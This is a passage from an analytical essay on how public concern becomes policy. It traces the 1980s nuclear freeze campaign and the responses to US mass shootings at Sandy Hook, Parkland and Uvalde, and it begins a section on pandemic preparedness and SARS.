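Randall Forsberg, a young arms control researcher, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed a common and attainable goal. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she suggested in mid-1979 that the groups unite behind two aims, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, but by December she had dropped the second. Several large peace groups were already calling on the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well, most Americans would agree with them.

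In April 1980 three religious peace organizations and Forsberg's own institute published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". In the four-page document, Forsberg argued that a freeze at existing levels would leave the two sides roughly equal, and that reductions could come later. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's history drawing on Reagan's White House papers, notes that a freeze had been proposed before. President Lyndon Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s, and in 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed one as an amendment to SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that the Senate was then debating.

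Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, also wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace organizations, then churches, unions and other large interest groups, then the general public. It would enter electoral politics only after that.

Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait, and in January 1980 Randy Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam War draft, began organizing there. He and other activists collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the November ballot in three state senate districts. Leaders of the national effort were dismayed, since an early defeat could have finished the idea. But the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. On the same day Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned for a military buildup, carried 33 of the communities, and 30 of those also voted for the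 freeze. If the two counts cover the same towns, every town he lost voted for it too.

Relations with the Soviet Union had meanwhile collapsed. In the 1970s the two governments had pursued détente, a policy of reducing tension, and signed several arms agreements. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente. The Senate never ratified the SALT II arms treaty, and President Jimmy Carter pushed for the MX, a missile with ten separately aimed warheads. In 1980 the press learned that he had also signed a directive making limited nuclear war part of official American planning.

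Reagan went much further after he took office in January 1981. He asked for the largest peacetime defense budget in American history, and his officials talked as if a country could fight, survive and perhaps win a nuclear war. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told members of Congress that in a European war the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes". Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said people could shelter in holes covered with doors and earth: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." In August 1981 the administration announced that it would produce neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. SANE circulated a letter of protest within days, and more than two dozen organizations signed it.

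The freeze groups had held their first national conference at Georgetown University that March. They chose Kehler as coordinator and turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups. They put the headquarters in St. Louis because they wanted the campaign to look like it came from the middle of the country.

The campaign reached most of the public in the spring of 1982. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a freeze resolution in Congress. The journalist Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, which described in detail what a nuclear war would do and had first appeared as essays in *The New Yorker*. It was the most prominent of more than 100 books on nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982. Ground Zero Week followed from April 18 to 25, with talks, films and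 vigils in 650 communities. Its organizer, Roger Molander, had worked on nuclear weapons at the National Security Council under three presidents.

On June 12, 1982, a huge crowd marched through New York City to a rally in Central Park. Overpeck writes of hundreds of thousands of marchers, Wittner and Maar say nearly a million, and Cortright's review gives an estimated one million in its text but about 750,000 in a photograph caption. Wittner and Maar also call the march the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. Campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. But 2.3 million people were fewer than 2% of American adults, so Fiske's conclusion that most people did nothing holds even for the movement's peak years.

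That autumn, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. Wisconsin voted in September and most of the others in November. The freeze won in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the localities. About a third of the national electorate could vote on it, which according to Wittner made it the largest single-issue referendum in U.S. history. None of these votes bound the federal government, and neither did the 1980 Massachusetts measure, which asked state officials to support a resolution urging the president to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union.

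Support for a freeze was even higher in opinion polls than on the ballots. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% favored a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in six polls in 1982. But in March 1982, when a *Newsweek* poll already showed 60% support, 43% had not heard of the freeze campaign. Much of this support came from people agreeing with an idea that an interviewer had described to them. Fiske cites evidence that Americans had favored a mutual freeze fairly steadily since 1945, so the campaign does not seem to have created the opinion, but it gave people a way to act on it.

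The California vote shows how much that opinion influenced voters. Freeze supporters collected more than 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising, including a commercial in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon played poker players betting matches in a room with gasoline on the floor. The White House and its allies campaigned against the ballot measure. It passed by 52% to 48%, with support well below the national polling average. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed the freeze, to the Senate. Some people must have voted for both the freeze and Wilson, so other things mattered more to them when choosing a senator.

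### Why the movement grew when it did

David Meyer, a political scientist who wrote a 1990 book about the campaign, is closely associated with the view that threatening government policy produces movements of this kind. The timing supports him. Both countries had enormous arsenals throughout the quiet 1970s, but their governments' actions and rhetoric changed around 1980. By the end of Reagan's first year, more than half of the people polled thought he took nuclear risks, and a third of those in the *Newsweek* poll thought his policies were making war more likely. Organizations such as Physicians for Social Responsibility revived after years of dormancy.

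Reagan cannot have started the movement, because Forsberg published her Call nine months before he took office and the Massachusetts towns voted on the day he was elected. The explanation works better if it includes Afghanistan and the last year of Carter's presidency. Protests in Western Europe also support it, because hundreds of thousands of people there opposed new American missiles in the same years, and their campaigns had not grown out of Forsberg's proposal.

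A simple, ready-made proposal explains the timing less well, since versions of the freeze had been around since the 1960s without causing any marches. But it helps explain how the movement spread so far beyond regular peace demonstrators. In polls, Americans supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor a treaty as supported the freeze. Forsberg's version asked the Soviets to stop too, so it was harder to dismiss as surrender. It was also short enough to put to a vote in a town meeting, whereas few citizens could have formed an opinion about the warhead limits in SALT II. Cortright argues that this let anybody have a view on a technical subject that a small group of experts had controlled. In punctuated equilibrium theory's terms, the proposal helped break a policy monopoly.

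Existing organizations usually called the town meetings. Jo and Nick Seidita, a California couple, read about the Massachusetts result in *The Nation* and began organizing among their fellow Unitarians in December 1980. By August 1981, 84 groups supported them. *Freezing the Arms Race* (Leavit 1983), a Harvard teaching case, emphasizes how Forsberg brought splinter peace groups into one coalition with a single theme. Hundreds of national organizations outside the peace movement, including the American Nurses Association and 25 labor unions, later endorsed the freeze.

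Churches gave the campaign meeting places and respectability. Most of the large Protestant denominations endorsed it, and a Gallup poll found evangelical Christians in favor by more than three to one, although Jerry Falwell, the best-known conservative evangelical, bought newspaper advertisements against it. Wittner and Maar count the Catholic bishops as supporters of the freeze, but Cortright says that the bishops' 1983 pastoral letter did not explicitly endorse it. The letter did call for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, in nearly the same words as Forsberg's proposal.

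These networks already existed in the 1970s, so they cannot explain why the movement grew in 1981 rather than 1975. They better explain how quickly it grew. Within two years of the Call, the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

The news media probably mattered least at the beginning. The campaign had won its Massachusetts votes, held a national conference and opened offices before most Americans heard of it. Coverage in the spring of 1982 helped turn a large network into a mass movement. Reporters had Schell's book to cover, along with two events that activists had planned, Ground Zero Week and the June rally.

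Fiske's review also found that antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than the average American. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and in believing that citizens could prevent it, a belief psychologists call political efficacy. People without that belief have little reason to join a campaign, however frightened they are. Town votes that the campaign could win were a good way to build political efficacy, which may be one reason the local strategy worked so well.

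That last step is an inference, because there has been little research on what drew people into the campaign. Kause (2026) surveyed the literature on what people believe, feel and do about nuclear weapons and found mostly scattered, one-off studies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, she mentions the freeze and says she still wants to know what motivates people to take part in such activism.

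### The events of autumn 1983

The freeze campaign does not meet most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It grew over three years, activists planned its main events, and the danger threatened everyone rather than a definable community. Three events in the autumn of 1983 come closer to meeting the criteria, but none of them helped the campaign much.

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone on board. The attack met the definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, rare and deadly, and the world learned of it almost at once. It made Americans trust the Soviet Union even less, and Maar believes that support for a freeze began to wane as a result. The polling average for 1983 doesn't show a decline, but it could easily hide one that started in September. A focusing event can therefore work against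 the people most worried about the danger.

In early November, according to Overpeck, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a nuclear attack. Historians have argued ever since about how close it came. The public knew nothing about it at the time, so it could not mobilize anybody, even though it may have been one of the worst near misses of the Cold War.

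Then, on November 20, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack and its aftermath in and around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, a record for a television film. It showed people what the harm would look like, and both sides of the freeze debate expected it to have the effect of a disaster. Freeze groups obtained advance copies and arranged viewing parties, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would frighten viewers into opposing Reagan's policies. The film was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was fiction, harmed nobody, and had been advertised in advance.

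An ABC executive had the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power plant accident, released two weeks before the real one at Three Mile Island. By the time the film was finished, the administration had learned to prepare for such events. One White House memo listed 26 possible responses. Officials decided not to dispute that nuclear war would be horrible and to present Reagan's policies as the way to prevent it. Secretary of State George Shultz made this argument in an interview immediately after the film aired, and an allied lobbying group held 110 press conferences around the country the next morning.

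The broadcast date was known in advance, so researchers could survey people before and after, which is rarely possible with a real disaster. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They found no shift in opinion about armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, the network and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new campaign. The only change was that Reagan gained support, as presidents often do in an international crisis.

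Fiske reviewed more than a dozen studies that looked for changes in policy preferences, with samples ranging from school classes to the whole country, and none found any. People did become more pessimistic about having food and medical care after an attack, and about surviving one. They also thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks. Some called a free telephone number or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information.

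Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argue in *Fallout From The Day After* that pollsters missed the film's effects by asking mainly about government policy. They interviewed members of the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and more people said they intended to do something about it, but people also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer wanted to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes were as visible in people who had not watched, which suggests that weeks of publicity had as much effect as the film.

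These findings are compatible. A film can make people think about a danger without changing what they want the government to do, particularly when about 70% of them already favor the policy its makers were thought to be promoting. Intending to act is also much easier than acting. The fall in efficacy is probably the most important result, given Fiske's evidence about activists. The film showed a catastrophe in detail but nobody preventing one, so it strengthened one of the two things that distinguish activists while weakening the other, their sense of efficacy.

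The timing was also poor. The House had voted on a freeze in May and the Senate had rejected one that autumn, so newly alarmed viewers had no bill to write to Congress about.

### How the White House contained the campaign

Reagan's staff took the freeze seriously from early on. In April 1982 an aide, Red Cavaney, warned in a memo that it might come to dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". He thought the administration could not neutralize the movement completely and advised against deriding people whose beliefs might be rooted in morality. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the White House would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze.

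Robert McFarlane, a national security official, ran an interdepartmental group whose members, drawn from the CIA, the State Department and the military, were to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Before the Wisconsin referendum, officials wrote to the governor, placed newspaper articles and sent speakers. In every state with a freeze measure on the ballot, the administration worked closely with a coalition that opposed it. This was issue containment on an unusual scale, and it mostly failed in the referenda.

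Reagan did not always follow the advice to avoid derision. In November 1982 he told reporters that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and the CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the campaign. In March 1983, in the speech in which he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan told a convention of evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

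Two weeks later Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a system that would shoot down incoming missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". Maar thinks the campaign could not recover from this, because the plan offered frightened people an alternative to a freeze and let Reagan present himself as the person who would make nuclear weapons useless. Some supporters of the system had foreseen this effect, including the physicist Edward Teller, who wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be an effective reply to the advocates of a freeze. This does not show that Reagan proposed the system for that reason, since he had for years disliked relying on the threat of retaliation.

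The campaign did worse in Congress than at the ballot box. Forsberg had wanted several more years of local organizing before anyone introduced legislation, but once Kennedy and Hatfield introduced it, her colleagues could hardly refuse to support them. Members of Congress then added one qualification after another. The resolution that the House passed in May 1983 was not binding, and it left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" a freeze would begin. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX missile. Members could support both measures and point to their freeze vote when constituents were worried. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze.

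The oil spill bill also spent years going back and forth between the two chambers, but its supporters eventually had a president willing to sign it. The freeze campaign addressed a well-known problem with a popular proposal, but no policy window opened, because only the president could negotiate with the Soviet Union and he opposed a freeze.

The campaign's remaining hope was to replace Reagan. All the leading Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its 1984 platform. McFarlane later told Wittner that the White House had considered the movement a serious threat to Reagan's re-election. But Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, never made arms control a defining issue, and Reagan had by then softened his language so much that it was difficult to portray him as a warmonger. Reagan won easily. Cortright and Maar disagree about how much his re-election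 harmed the movement. Maar calls the damage irreparable in his later book, while Cortright thinks he exaggerates, because other disarmament groups kept gaining members.

News coverage of the freeze had already fallen sharply after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the combined organization, later called Peace Action, still exists. The wider public lost interest again. The FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns, although it described the danger as significant and growing.

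### The dispute over Reagan's change of course

No president negotiated a freeze, but the United States and the Soviet Union later went further in some ways. From 1987 they agreed to destroy whole categories of weapons, and by the early 1990s both had stopped nuclear testing. Wittner concludes that the campaign therefore succeeded, while other historians credit Reagan himself or Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985.

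The evidence that the campaign had an influence is strongest for Reagan's rhetoric. In a radio address on April 17, 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Kennedy and Hatfield had announced their resolution the month before. Cavaney's memo was dated the day before the address, and Ground Zero Week began the day after. Reagan's own staff were discussing in writing how to respond to the movement, so it is hard to believe that the speech was unrelated to it.

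Reagan's actions are harder to explain. Maar cites several historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, who portray him as having always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and who attribute the missile shield and the later treaties to his own convictions. Maar objects that this neglects his first term, when he left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control and his government's proposals seemed designed to be rejected. One was the "zero option" of 1981, under which the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and NATO would not deploy new ones in Europe. Most observers thought it was a delaying tactic. But the 1987 treaty had much the same terms, which makes it harder to argue that the movement dictated them.

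Both sides can cite a conversation that Shultz recalled from the autumn of 1983. Reagan told him that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark starts with domestic politics but ends with an idea that neither the voters nor his advisers had asked for. The most natural reading is that the protests gave Reagan a reason to act on something he already believed. He had also recently seen *The Day After* at a private screening and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Kingdon's original definition of focusing events included the personal experiences of policy makers, and the film may have affected Reagan more than it affected the other 100 million viewers.

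Gorbachev's role is a problem for any account that explains the arms control agreements through American politics alone. Talks in Reagan's first term produced no agreements, which came only after the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted them. Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev often met Western peace activists, including leaders of the freeze campaign, stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organizations. But he was talking about an international movement, of which the American freeze was only one part, and politicians have reasons to give foreign admirers more credit than they deserve.

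On this evidence, the campaign very probably changed Reagan's language and made it politically damaging for him to refuse to negotiate. There is much less reason to think that it determined what he and Gorbachev agreed on, or that Reagan would have reached any agreement with a different Soviet leader.

The freeze campaign's effect on Congress is easier to trace, though it came late and few people noticed. Over five years of lobbying, a parallel campaign against the MX helped cut the number of missiles from 200 to 50. Activists at the freeze campaign's 1985 conference decided to ask Congress to stop funding nuclear weapons development, and after several more years of work, Congress cut off funding for testing. Cortright, who reports both results, was running one of the organizations responsible and may be inclined to credit them. Still, these measures were binding, unlike the 1983 resolution,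 and the groups that lobbied for them had kept their members and staff long after television coverage faded.

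## Mass shootings and gun law in the United States

The United States has had many mass shootings, and about nine people in ten support one proposal for stricter gun laws, yet Congress passed hardly any new restrictions between the mid-1990s and 2022. The nuclear freeze campaign also had a popular proposal, but there was no disaster to draw attention to it.

A mass shooting meets most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It is sudden, it kills people in a definable place such as a school, and officials and the public learn of it within hours. It is less clear that mass shootings are rare enough. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) counts 169 between 1989 and 2014, about six or seven a year. It includes only incidents with at least four deaths, and leaves out gang violence and most killings within families.

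### Sandy Hook and the Senate vote of April 2013

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Mass shootings came first in the Associated Press's vote on the year's top news topic, ahead of the presidential election, according to *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events*.

Federal law already required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to check a buyer's record. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed extending the checks to private sales at gun shows and through advertisements. Their amendment exempted sales between friends and relatives and outlawed a federal gun registry, which gun owners feared. In polls that winter, around 90% of Americans favored checks on all gun sales.

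On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, six votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Republicans supported it. Four Democrats, from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, opposed it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, switched his vote to "no" only so that he could bring it up again. An assault weapons ban received 40 votes.

Even that month, only about 4% of Americans named guns when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. After the vote, the Pew Research Center found that 47% of the public were angry or disappointed and 39% were relieved or happy. If nine in ten people had wanted this bill, far fewer would have welcomed its defeat. Many had apparently agreed with the idea of background checks when an interviewer described it, but followed their party once it became a bill that Obama supported.

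Connecticut passed a strict gun law that same month. John McKinney, the Republican leader in the state senate, whose district included Newtown, helped negotiate it with the Democratic majority (Chen and Kappelman, *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, 2025). Chen and Kappelman suspect that he was an exception.

### What state legislatures do after a shooting

Luca and his colleagues examined whether cases like Connecticut's were typical, using 20,409 gun bills introduced in the fifty states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared the change in a state after a mass shooting with the change over the same period in states without one, a difference-in-differences design that removes national trends affecting every state alike. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study read summaries of the laws and judged whether each tightened or loosened restrictions.

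A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened. The average state had about 16 gun bills a year, so that is two or three more. Shootings with more deaths or more television coverage produced more bills. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, but Luca and colleagues estimate very roughly that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

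The laws that followed depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening restrictions | +115% | No significant change |
| Laws tightening restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

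Shootings therefore led mainly to looser gun laws, and only in Republican states. After a 2018 shooting at Santa Fe High School in Texas, for instance, legislators expanded a program that trains teachers to carry weapons.

The doubling started from a low rate. States passed a clearly loosening law only about once every four years on average, so even in Republican states a shooting led to well under one extra law. Over the whole period, states passed almost three times as many tightening laws as loosening ones. The coders also disagreed about nearly half of the laws, and the researchers could use only 37% of them to measure whether gun law was tightening or loosening. After shootings with ten or more deaths, tightening laws did increase under both parties, but this finding rests on only eleven cases. The design also cannot detect a national reaction, for example if Sandy Hook changed laws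 in every state.

One explanation for the partisan pattern is that shootings lead legislators to work on gun policy without changing the policies they want. Chen and Kappelman tested whether shootings change legislators' positions. They scored 14,585 state legislators on how often they voted for restrictive gun bills between 2011 and 2022, then compared those who had a mass shooting in their district with those who did not. Across 53 shootings, the average effect was close to zero, and they could rule out all but small changes. Their method might miss a shooting that moved a whole legislature at once, but the result is good evidence that a mass shooting in legislators' own districts does not usually change their votes on guns.

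### An organized minority and rival solutions

A senator can sensibly vote against a measure that 90% of voters support. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 voters favor background checks and 100 oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents will choose a candidate on this issue alone, supporting background checks gains the senator 18 votes and loses 25.

The invented percentages are consistent with research on the two sides. Luca and his colleagues cite survey evidence that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to write letters or donate money, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights organization. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* reports that interest in reform peaks within four days of a shooting, while conservative gun owners vote reliably and punish politicians for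 even modest moves toward reform. Colorado Democrats passed background checks in March 2013, and that September gun owners forced recall elections that removed two state senators, including the senate president. In an article that The Fulcrum republished, Poliquin argues that senators who crossed party lines on guns would be at odds with the voters they need.

Parties can add to this pressure. A California Republican told Chen and Kappelman that after a shooting in the legislator's district, party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would cost "$1,000,000 per Tweet", meaning the extra money the party would need to defend the seat. The researchers could not confirm the story, but the legislator posted nothing about gun policy for 181 days.

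People also disagree about what causes mass shootings. Nobody disputed that oil in the water was the problem after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, but after a school shooting, some people blame easy access to guns, some blame untreated mental illness, and others blame the lack of anyone armed at the school. Each explanation has its own remedy, which groups on every side had ready before the shooting. A week after Sandy Hook, Wayne LaPierre of the NRA called for armed guards in every school. Oil companies had hoped to keep a spill from leading to new laws, but LaPierre was using the shooting to ask for one. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as their example of events that get onto the agenda but seldom change policy because rival accounts crowd each other out.

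Many voters support several of these remedies. *Demographic differences in perceived effectiveness for policies to prevent school shootings* cites a national survey in which majorities supported background checks and waiting periods, but also metal detectors, security cameras and more counseling. Most opposed limits on the number or type of guns a person could own. A legislator who votes for cameras and counselors can therefore fairly claim to have done something popular about school shootings.

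The Manchin–Toomey amendment also did not address how the Sandy Hook gunman got his weapons. His mother had bought them legally, so background checks on private sales would not have stopped him. Opponents pointed this out repeatedly, and supporters had to argue that the amendment would prevent other killings.

### Shootings that strengthen the opposing side

Mass shootings also lead people to buy guns. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* cites research showing large increases in handgun sales in California after Sandy Hook and after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Some buyers want protection, and others expect new restrictions and buy while they can. As a result, more people own guns that a later law might restrict.

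Researchers disagree about which side gains more active supporters. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) looked for sudden jumps in daily data around 44 shootings. After the shootings with the most news coverage, Americans searched far more for both "gun control" and "gun rights", but petition signatures and donations to political action committees (PACs) rose only on the gun-control side. Shootings with little coverage had almost no effect on anything the study measured. By contrast, Roemer's *School shootings increase NRA donations*, which analyzed 225,000 donations to the NRA's PAC, found substantial increases after school shootings in both the amounts and the number of donors.

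The methods may explain the conflict. Reny and his colleagues could detect only a visible jump in national totals within days, while Roemer used a difference-in-differences design, which can detect smaller or slower changes. The petition result is also weaker than it looks, because people had started the three large gun-control petitions in response to shootings, and the gun-rights petitions were much smaller. It seems safest to conclude that a prominent shooting mobilizes both sides, and that gun-control supporters probably respond more visibly at first.

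### Votes and turnout

García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe found that the Democratic share of a county's presidential vote rose by almost five points after a "rampage" school shooting. Most of this very large effect disappears after adjusting for earlier voting trends, because shootings tended to happen in counties that were already becoming more Democratic. Without that adjustment, the same method makes shootings appear to have raised the Democratic vote in elections up to twenty years before they took place.

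Markarian and Newman (2024), in *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy*, accept this but argue that a vote for president is the wrong thing to measure, since Americans rarely name guns as the issue that decides it. They instead studied a Washington State referendum on letting courts remove guns from dangerous people, held less than seven weeks after a gunman killed five people at a mall in Burlington, Washington, in September 2016. Support was about three percentage points higher within five miles of the mall than farther away, after adjusting for how the same precincts had voted on background checks two years earlier. The effect faded with distance. The measure passed with 69% of the vote and would have passed easily without the effect.

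Kelsey Shoub and Kevin Morris studied turnout in much smaller areas than counties. When a shooting happened in the weeks before an election, turnout rose by up to ten points within half a mile but not at all beyond about five miles, according to UMass Amherst's *Mass Shootings Spur Local Voter Turnout but Don’t Sway Presidential Vote Choices*. The increase was mostly in heavily Democratic neighborhoods, and presidential choices did not change. California voters near shootings gave more support to a 2016 measure on ammunition sales and large magazines, though Hedrih (2025), in *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices*, cautions that this is only an association.

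Given these results, a senator has little reason to fear defeat for voting against gun control after a shooting, because the extra voters live close to the scene, mostly in places that Democrats already win. In a referendum, voters can support a gun law without voting against their party, but there is no federal referendum.

### Parkland and the Florida law of 2018

On February 14, 2018, a nineteen-year-old killed seventeen people with a legally bought rifle at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Within days, surviving students were giving interviews and confronting politicians. They organized the March for Our Lives, which brought hundreds of thousands of people to Washington on March 24, with hundreds of smaller marches elsewhere. In Gallup's March poll, 13% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem, about three times the share in April 2013.

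Florida had a Republican legislature and a Republican governor, Rick Scott, whom the NRA had rated highly. Scott signed a gun law 23 days after the shooting, and the NRA sued the same day. The law raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21, extended a three-day waiting period to long guns, and let courts temporarily take guns from people they judged dangerous. Five states already had such "red flag" laws, so Florida's legislators had models to copy.

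The number of deaths cannot explain why Florida acted after the Parkland shooting. When a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, the same party controlled the legislature and passed no new restrictions. But the Pulse shooting happened in June, when the legislature was not meeting, and Republican leaders refused to call a special session. The Parkland shooting happened with three weeks of the session left, and students were soon in the state capitol asking legislators to act before the session ended. Pulse may still have contributed. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy windows seldom open because of a single event, and instead open as experience with a problem accumulates.

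The Florida law also included a proposal from the gun-rights side, a program to arm some school employees, and many Democrats voted against the bill because of it. The next year, in response to the same shooting, legislators extended the program to classroom teachers.

### Uvalde and the federal law of 2022

Congress did much less after Parkland. It passed a modest measure to improve the records used in background checks. In 2019 the House passed a bill requiring universal background checks, but the Senate never took it up.

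On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after another gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who had represented Newtown in the House, began negotiating with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. A month later the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33, with fifteen Republicans in favor. President Biden signed it on June 25.

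The act lengthened background checks for buyers under 21, paid states to run red flag laws and other crisis programs, and barred more people convicted of domestic violence from having guns. It also spent billions of dollars on mental health and school safety. It did not require checks on all private sales, so in that respect it was weaker than the amendment that failed in 2013.

Sandy Hook and Uvalde were very similar events, so the different results must come mostly from what changed between them. By 2022, gun-control supporters were much better organized. Shannon Watts had founded Moms Demand Action the day after Sandy Hook, and it became part of Everytown for Gun Safety, a group with paid staff and volunteers in every state. Nineteen states also had red flag laws by then, so Congress could fund something that already existed. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this kind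 of organizing to produce advocates who, unlike earlier campaigners, would be ready to promote specific policies whenever guns were in the news.

The NRA was also weaker. *Approval of the National Rifle Association and political violence* suggests that the NRA had its unusual political influence before it tried and failed to declare bankruptcy and a court found its leaders corrupt. Only the bankruptcy case, in 2021, came early enough to affect the vote, and 27% of adults still strongly approved of the NRA in 2022.

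The accumulation of shootings alone is a less convincing explanation. Neither Las Vegas in 2017, where a gunman killed about sixty people, nor El Paso in 2019 led to a comparable law. These shootings may have contributed by bringing the organizations recruits and making some Republicans want to vote for some gun legislation. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, supported the act and said he hoped suburban voters would view it favorably.

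The content of the bill probably mattered at least as much. The Uvalde and Buffalo gunmen were both eighteen and had bought their rifles legally, so longer checks on young buyers were an obvious response. The checks on private sales proposed after Sandy Hook had not followed so obviously from that shooting. The bill also funded schools and mental health, a remedy Republicans already favored. Few of the fifteen Republican senators who backed it took an immediate risk, since only two were up for re-election that year. Even so, delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed Cornyn while he was still negotiating.

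## Pandemic preparedness from SARS to 2019

Unlike gun control, pandemic preparedness has almost no organized opposition, but Congress did not sustain it either. Public health experts had warned for decades that there would be another influenza pandemic like that of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, but voters rarely mentioned the danger. Between 2003 and 2014, four outbreaks brought it to Americans' attention, and each killed far fewer Americans than officials had feared.

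The United States had already started preparing in response to bioterrorism. Soon after September 11, 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously, and Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, date the modern American effort from that law. State and local health departments got $940 million for 2002. Hospitals got $135 million, although an estimate the next year put their needs at more than $11 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

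### SARS, 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus new to humans, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed over 770, none of them in the United States.

*SARS in Toronto and the U.S.* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2003) found that 26% of Americans were nonetheless concerned that they or a close relative would catch SARS within a year, compared with 42% of people in Toronto, which had the largest outbreak outside Asia. In the United States, 16% used disinfectant against SARS and 9% avoided Asian restaurants or shops. A senator told a U.S. Senate hearing that restaurant bookings in Boston's Chinatown had fallen by over 60%. *Fear and Stigma* reports that a public information line run for the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received 7,327 calls about SARS in May alone.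 These people were trying to protect themselves or find out more, but they were not organizing, and nobody had given them a bill to support.

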